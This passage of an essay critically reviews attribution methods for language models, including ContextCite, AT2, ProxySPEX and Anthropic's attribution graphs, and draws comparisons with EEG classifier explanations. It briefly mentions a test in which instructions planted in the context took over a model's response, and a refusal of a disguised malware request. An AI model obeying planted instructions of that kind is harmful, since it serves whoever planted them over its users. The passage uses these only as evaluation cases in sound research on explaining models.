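ContextCite deletes sentences outright, so it doesn't need the substitute signal that causes so much trouble with electrodes, though deletion can still leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. ContextCite also doesn't give more weight to samples closer to the original input, as LIME does, so its scores describe how the model behaves with about half the text missing.

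In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite scored 98 sentences using only 32 shortened texts. The emotion study probably also had too few copies per feature, but ContextCite's small number is easier to justify. The team first checked that only a handful of sentences usually affect a statement, and the lasso can work with few copies when that is true. They also tested the surrogate on new shortened texts.

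They score explanations in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring pieces. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, across random deletions, between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities. Because LDS compares only rankings, a surrogate that exaggerated every effect tenfold could still score a perfect 1.

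With 32 shortened texts per statement, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as averaging the network's attention weights. To test it on cases where the answer was known in advance, the team planted instructions in the text that took over the model's response. ContextCite gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

Later measurements also support the surrogate link. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) report in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that ContextCite had LDS values of 0.77 to 0.97 across three models and three main datasets. They point out that LDS favours methods that, like ContextCite, fit their scores to random deletions.

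A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked sentence is the most important one. AttriBoT is a method that estimates the effect of deleting each piece alone. On questions that require combining several documents, ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS than AttriBoT for Qwen3-8B (0.87 against 0.85). Yet deleting AttriBoT's top-ranked piece lowered the log-probability about twice as much as deleting ContextCite's (92 against 45).

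### Faster and more flexible successors

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids repeating the deletions for every statement. AT2 uses the network's attention weights to predict the effect of a deletion. These weights determine how much information each token (a word or part of a word) takes from earlier ones. Many attention heads compute such weights in parallel, and AT2 learns one coefficient per head.

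Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those of surrogates that need at least 32 runs per statement. AT2 therefore takes less computation overall after roughly 2,000 statements. It uses the network's internals, but only to predict the effects of deletions. A head with a large coefficient might merely attend to the same words as the heads that carry the information.

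Using a smaller model as a stand-in also saves time, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that attributions from smaller models were less faithful to the target model.

Weighted sums also can't represent words that matter only in combination, and the same is true for electrodes. In *SPEX* (2025), LIME was among the most faithful of the methods that score each piece of the input separately, but a surrogate that included interactions was significantly more faithful. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to a model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the most influential combinations. Its surrogates were about 15% to 25% more faithful than weighted sums and needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

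The weighted sum's accuracy levelled off as the team added runs, so more sampling would probably not have closed the gap. However, ProxySPEX still needs between 768 and 3,072 runs for a text of 64 sentences, according to the team's formula, compared with 32 for the version of ContextCite that uses the fewest. Butler and colleagues describe finding influential combinations as a precursor to asking how the model computes with them.

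Researchers have also extended surrogates to agents and closed models. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses ContextCite to trace an agent's output to earlier turns of a conversation, then those turns to their own sources. For every model tested, this worked better than applying ContextCite once. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) explains models such as GPT-4o-Mini using only prompts and outputs, and includes LIME as a baseline. Its surrogate is a network with about 181 million parameters, so a reader can't inspect it as they would LIME's coefficients.

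The latest method, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), estimates the effect of deleting each piece of the prompt alone. The paper proves that the number of evaluations needed depends on the required accuracy but not, beyond a certain point, on the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that higher-order effects, including those of combinations of pieces, shrink quickly as pieces fade out. This assumption serves the same purpose as the limit on steepness that makes a gradient informative about nearby inputs.

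Their experiment is only a proof of concept, using one prompt with 12 passages and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The question was what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh passage had the answer (blue). The estimated effects shrank over the first four orders, as they must for stability, but the team had first set the seventh passage aside and measured its effect exactly. They acknowledge that deleting each passage in turn may be faster for a prompt this short.

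### When the model already knows the answer

Two passages that both say the coating turns blue can each get a score near zero, just as neighbouring electrodes can. The duplicate can also be something the model learned in training.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and then giving them passages from the same collection. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after training, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top ranks. The overlap was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also used the methods' scores to predict whether each passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

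Calling the attributions unfaithful seems too strong if they are only meant to show which passages the answer depends on. When the model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score is correct. But a low score doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model couldn't have used it. The near-chance result is also hard to interpret, because the correct labels record which collection a passage came from, not which source the model used in its answer.

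Another of their results shows how much depends on the choice of test. For Qwen3-32B before the extra training, they compared accuracy with no text, with the full text and with parts of it:

| Change to the text | Result for ContextCite's top-ranked passage |
|---|---|
| Keep only this passage | Recovers 57% of the accuracy gained from the full text |
| Delete only this passage | Loses 7% of the gain |

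So the passage does fairly well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, probably because the other passages hold much of the same information.

Editing a passage would test the label link better than deleting it. In the prompt about the coating, a researcher could change "blue" to "green" and see whether the answer changes too. Adding a second coating that turns red should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer did change, the model might be responding to any colour near the word "coating". Even if the model passed every such test, that would not establish the mechanism link.

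### How to build an attribution graph

Attribution graphs describe a network's internal steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a version of the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A language model alternates between two kinds of computation. Attention moves information between tokens, and blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token. Because single MLP units are hard to interpret, the team trains a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding the activations it receives:

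aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ), ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗaₖ

Here xₖ is the information entering layer k, and aₖ is the list of feature activations there. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer l is ŷₗ, which sums contributions from layer l and all earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights E and D to bring ŷₗ close to the real output yₗ while keeping few features active.

To explain one prompt, the team then takes these steps:

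1. Replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction. This gives the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors it uses to rescale activations. Hold both fixed.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to yₗ − ŷₗ, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed. Hold this fixed too.
4. Draw a graph of the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from times the weight connecting the two.
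5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, each feature's input is the sum of its incoming arrows. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", the graph has routes to that output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features that promote the word's first letter.

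After step 3, the corrected model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original, however bad the transcoder is. For example, if an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2 and the total is 10. If the transcoder predicted 0, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be 10.

The match can fail when something changes. Suppose a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, and the real MLP output falls to 6 while the transcoder's prediction falls to 7. The error term stays at 2, so the corrected model gives 9 instead of 6. An exact match on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism, just as a perfect R-squared means little when LIME has fewer copies than features.

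A LIME surrogate maps inputs directly to the output, but a replacement model makes predictions for every layer, so researchers can compare its intermediate values with the network's. This comparison would distinguish network A, which holds the power on each side of the head separately, from network B, which holds only the difference. However, the replacement model is still a substitute for the network, so researchers have to measure its accuracy without the corrections or after an intervention.

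### How well do the graphs match the original model?

Ameisen and colleagues report several measurements:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts where the uncorrected replacement model picks the same next token as the research model | 50% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs, research model | 11.5% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of influence traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error terms, one example graph | 61% |
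| Rank correlation between the graph's predicted influence of one feature on another and the measured effect, 20 prompts | 0.72 |

The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts. The team kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still quotes this figure when describing the method.

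Other teams report higher numbers for smaller models, though on different prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training these transcoders, traces about 80% of the influence in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B back to the prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that its replacement model chose the same next token as the original 0.6-billion-parameter model 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes from this that a poor replacement does not explain why certain circuits were missing from its results, but matching next tokens are evidence only about outputs.

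The rank correlation of 0.72 is better evidence for the mechanism link because it comes from interventions on the original model. The team changes a feature's activation, inserts the resulting MLP outputs into the original model over a chosen range of layers, and lets the later layers run. It then compares the effects on other features with the graph's predictions.

Part of this agreement is almost automatic, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the graph has a direct arrow from feature A to feature B, changing A will nearly always change B as predicted, because the arrow's strength comes from the same weights that carry the change. Indirect effects are the informative part. If B excites C, and C promotes a word, the test is whether suppressing A also weakens C and the word. The 0.72 presumably includes some direct effects, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

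After an intervention, the discrepancies between the changes in the corrected model and those in the original also grow with each layer. One layer later, the changes still point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is the same direction). The graphs therefore seem most reliable for short chains of cause and effect.

In the case studies, the team made choices that made the predicted effects more likely to appear. It often set features to the negative of their original value instead of zero, and used the range of layers with the largest effect. For the acronym, suppressing the feature for "say a word with A in this position" had little effect at a factor of −1 and a clear effect at −5. The team attributes this to each feature capturing only part of a mechanism. That may be right, but activations at −5 times their usual value could also be as unnatural for a language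 model as a flat line at one electrode is for an EEG network.

The most specific result is for 36 + 59, where the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. This is hard to explain unless the two routes are at least partly separate. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92.

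### What the graphs leave out

Because a graph holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. They could trace the answer "B" to features that respond to the correct option, but nothing in the graph explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they would not reveal the omission.

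The error terms matter most on unusual inputs. In another example, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. People who want to know how a model handles disguised requests would most need an explanation in cases like this.

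A transcoder can remove steps that the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a graph with a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder combined them all into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

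### Sensible labels from random networks

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts where the feature is most active. In automated versions, a language model writes a description, which is then tested on how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. A high score seems to show that the feature is a concept the network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models, both for the quality of their labels and for how well they reconstructed the activations. The EEG equivalent would be an electrode map that still looks lateralised after the classifier's weights are randomised.

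The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. The word "Tuesday" produces a different pattern of activations from "apple" even if the weights are random, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in either a trained or a random network. The label may be accurate in both cases, so an accurate label isn't evidence that the network learned anything about Tuesdays in training.

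One defence is that a single average score shouldn't be expected to identify learned concepts, and that trained networks may still have more abstract features. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They treat the usual scores as useful but insufficient, and recommend random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made a different comparison. They kept the trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active, and trained the rest.

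| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features predict a property of the text | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How well changing features has the intended effect | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If the first row gave the probability that a feature gets a sensible label, a sensible label would multiply the odds in favour of the trained autoencoder by only 1.03 (0.90/0.87). Such a label would be about as uninformative as a match in the EEG test if any left-right difference near the motor cortex counted as one.

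The last row shows that an edit can work even when the feature isn't one of the network's own units of computation. This is more surprising, because intervention is supposed to be the stronger kind of evidence. In a synthetic test where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations. *CLT-Forge*'s transcoders explain about 70% to 80%. Transcoders are a different kind of model, so the recovery rate may not carry over, but explained variation alone can't show whether their features are real.

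The same control would be useful for attribution graphs. A team could build graphs with a partly random transcoder and measure how well they predict the effects of interventions. The direct arrows would probably predict almost as well as those from a trained transcoder, since their effects follow from the weights whatever the features mean. If the predictions for indirect effects got much worse, that would be good evidence that the trained features capture something about the mechanism.

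### Where the comparison with EEG fails

Interventions on language models are easy and exact. A researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times and set one internal value to the intended number. *circuit-tracer*, a free software package on PyPI, lets anyone set a transcoder feature to a chosen value and observe how the output changes. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the attribution-graph work.

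Interventions on the internals of an EEG network are as exact as those on a language model, since both are computer programs. But text is easier to edit realistically than an EEG recording. Anyone can write a new sentence in ordinary English in which the coating turns green, while it is hard to change only the mu rhythm over the left motor cortex in a recording and be sure that a head could produce the result. The label link is therefore much easier to test for a passage of text than the brain link is for an electrode.

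Researchers usually have no independent expectation, like contralateral motor control, against which to check explanations of language models. Neuroscientists worked out which side of the brain should respond to a hand movement without looking at any classifier, but there is no similar body of knowledge about which features a language model should use to refuse a request or recognise a famous name. Researchers often judge a graph by whether it resembles how a person might solve the problem, which tests its plausibility.

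Addition shows how a graph that matches expectations can mislead. The graph for 36 + 59 has parallel routes for the size of the sum and its last digit, and the interventions mostly support it. Ameisen and colleagues say that earlier studies of individual neurons found similar shortcuts. Yet someone who expected the model to add the last digits and carry the one would have found a graph with those steps very convincing.

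Mathematics also gives a reason to expect intermediate features, independent of people's habits. Suppose a feature adds separate contributions from two numbers and becomes active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The graphs do contain intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, though, because the transcoder's features have the same limitation and would need intermediate steps even if the original model somehow didn't.

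Arithmetic also lets researchers check a label against every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Some labels they had chosen from ordinary text were wrong. For instance, they had taken the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", but a feature for sums ending in 5 should also respond to 7 plus 8. Nobody can list every input on which a feature labelled "harmful request" should be active, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to notice.
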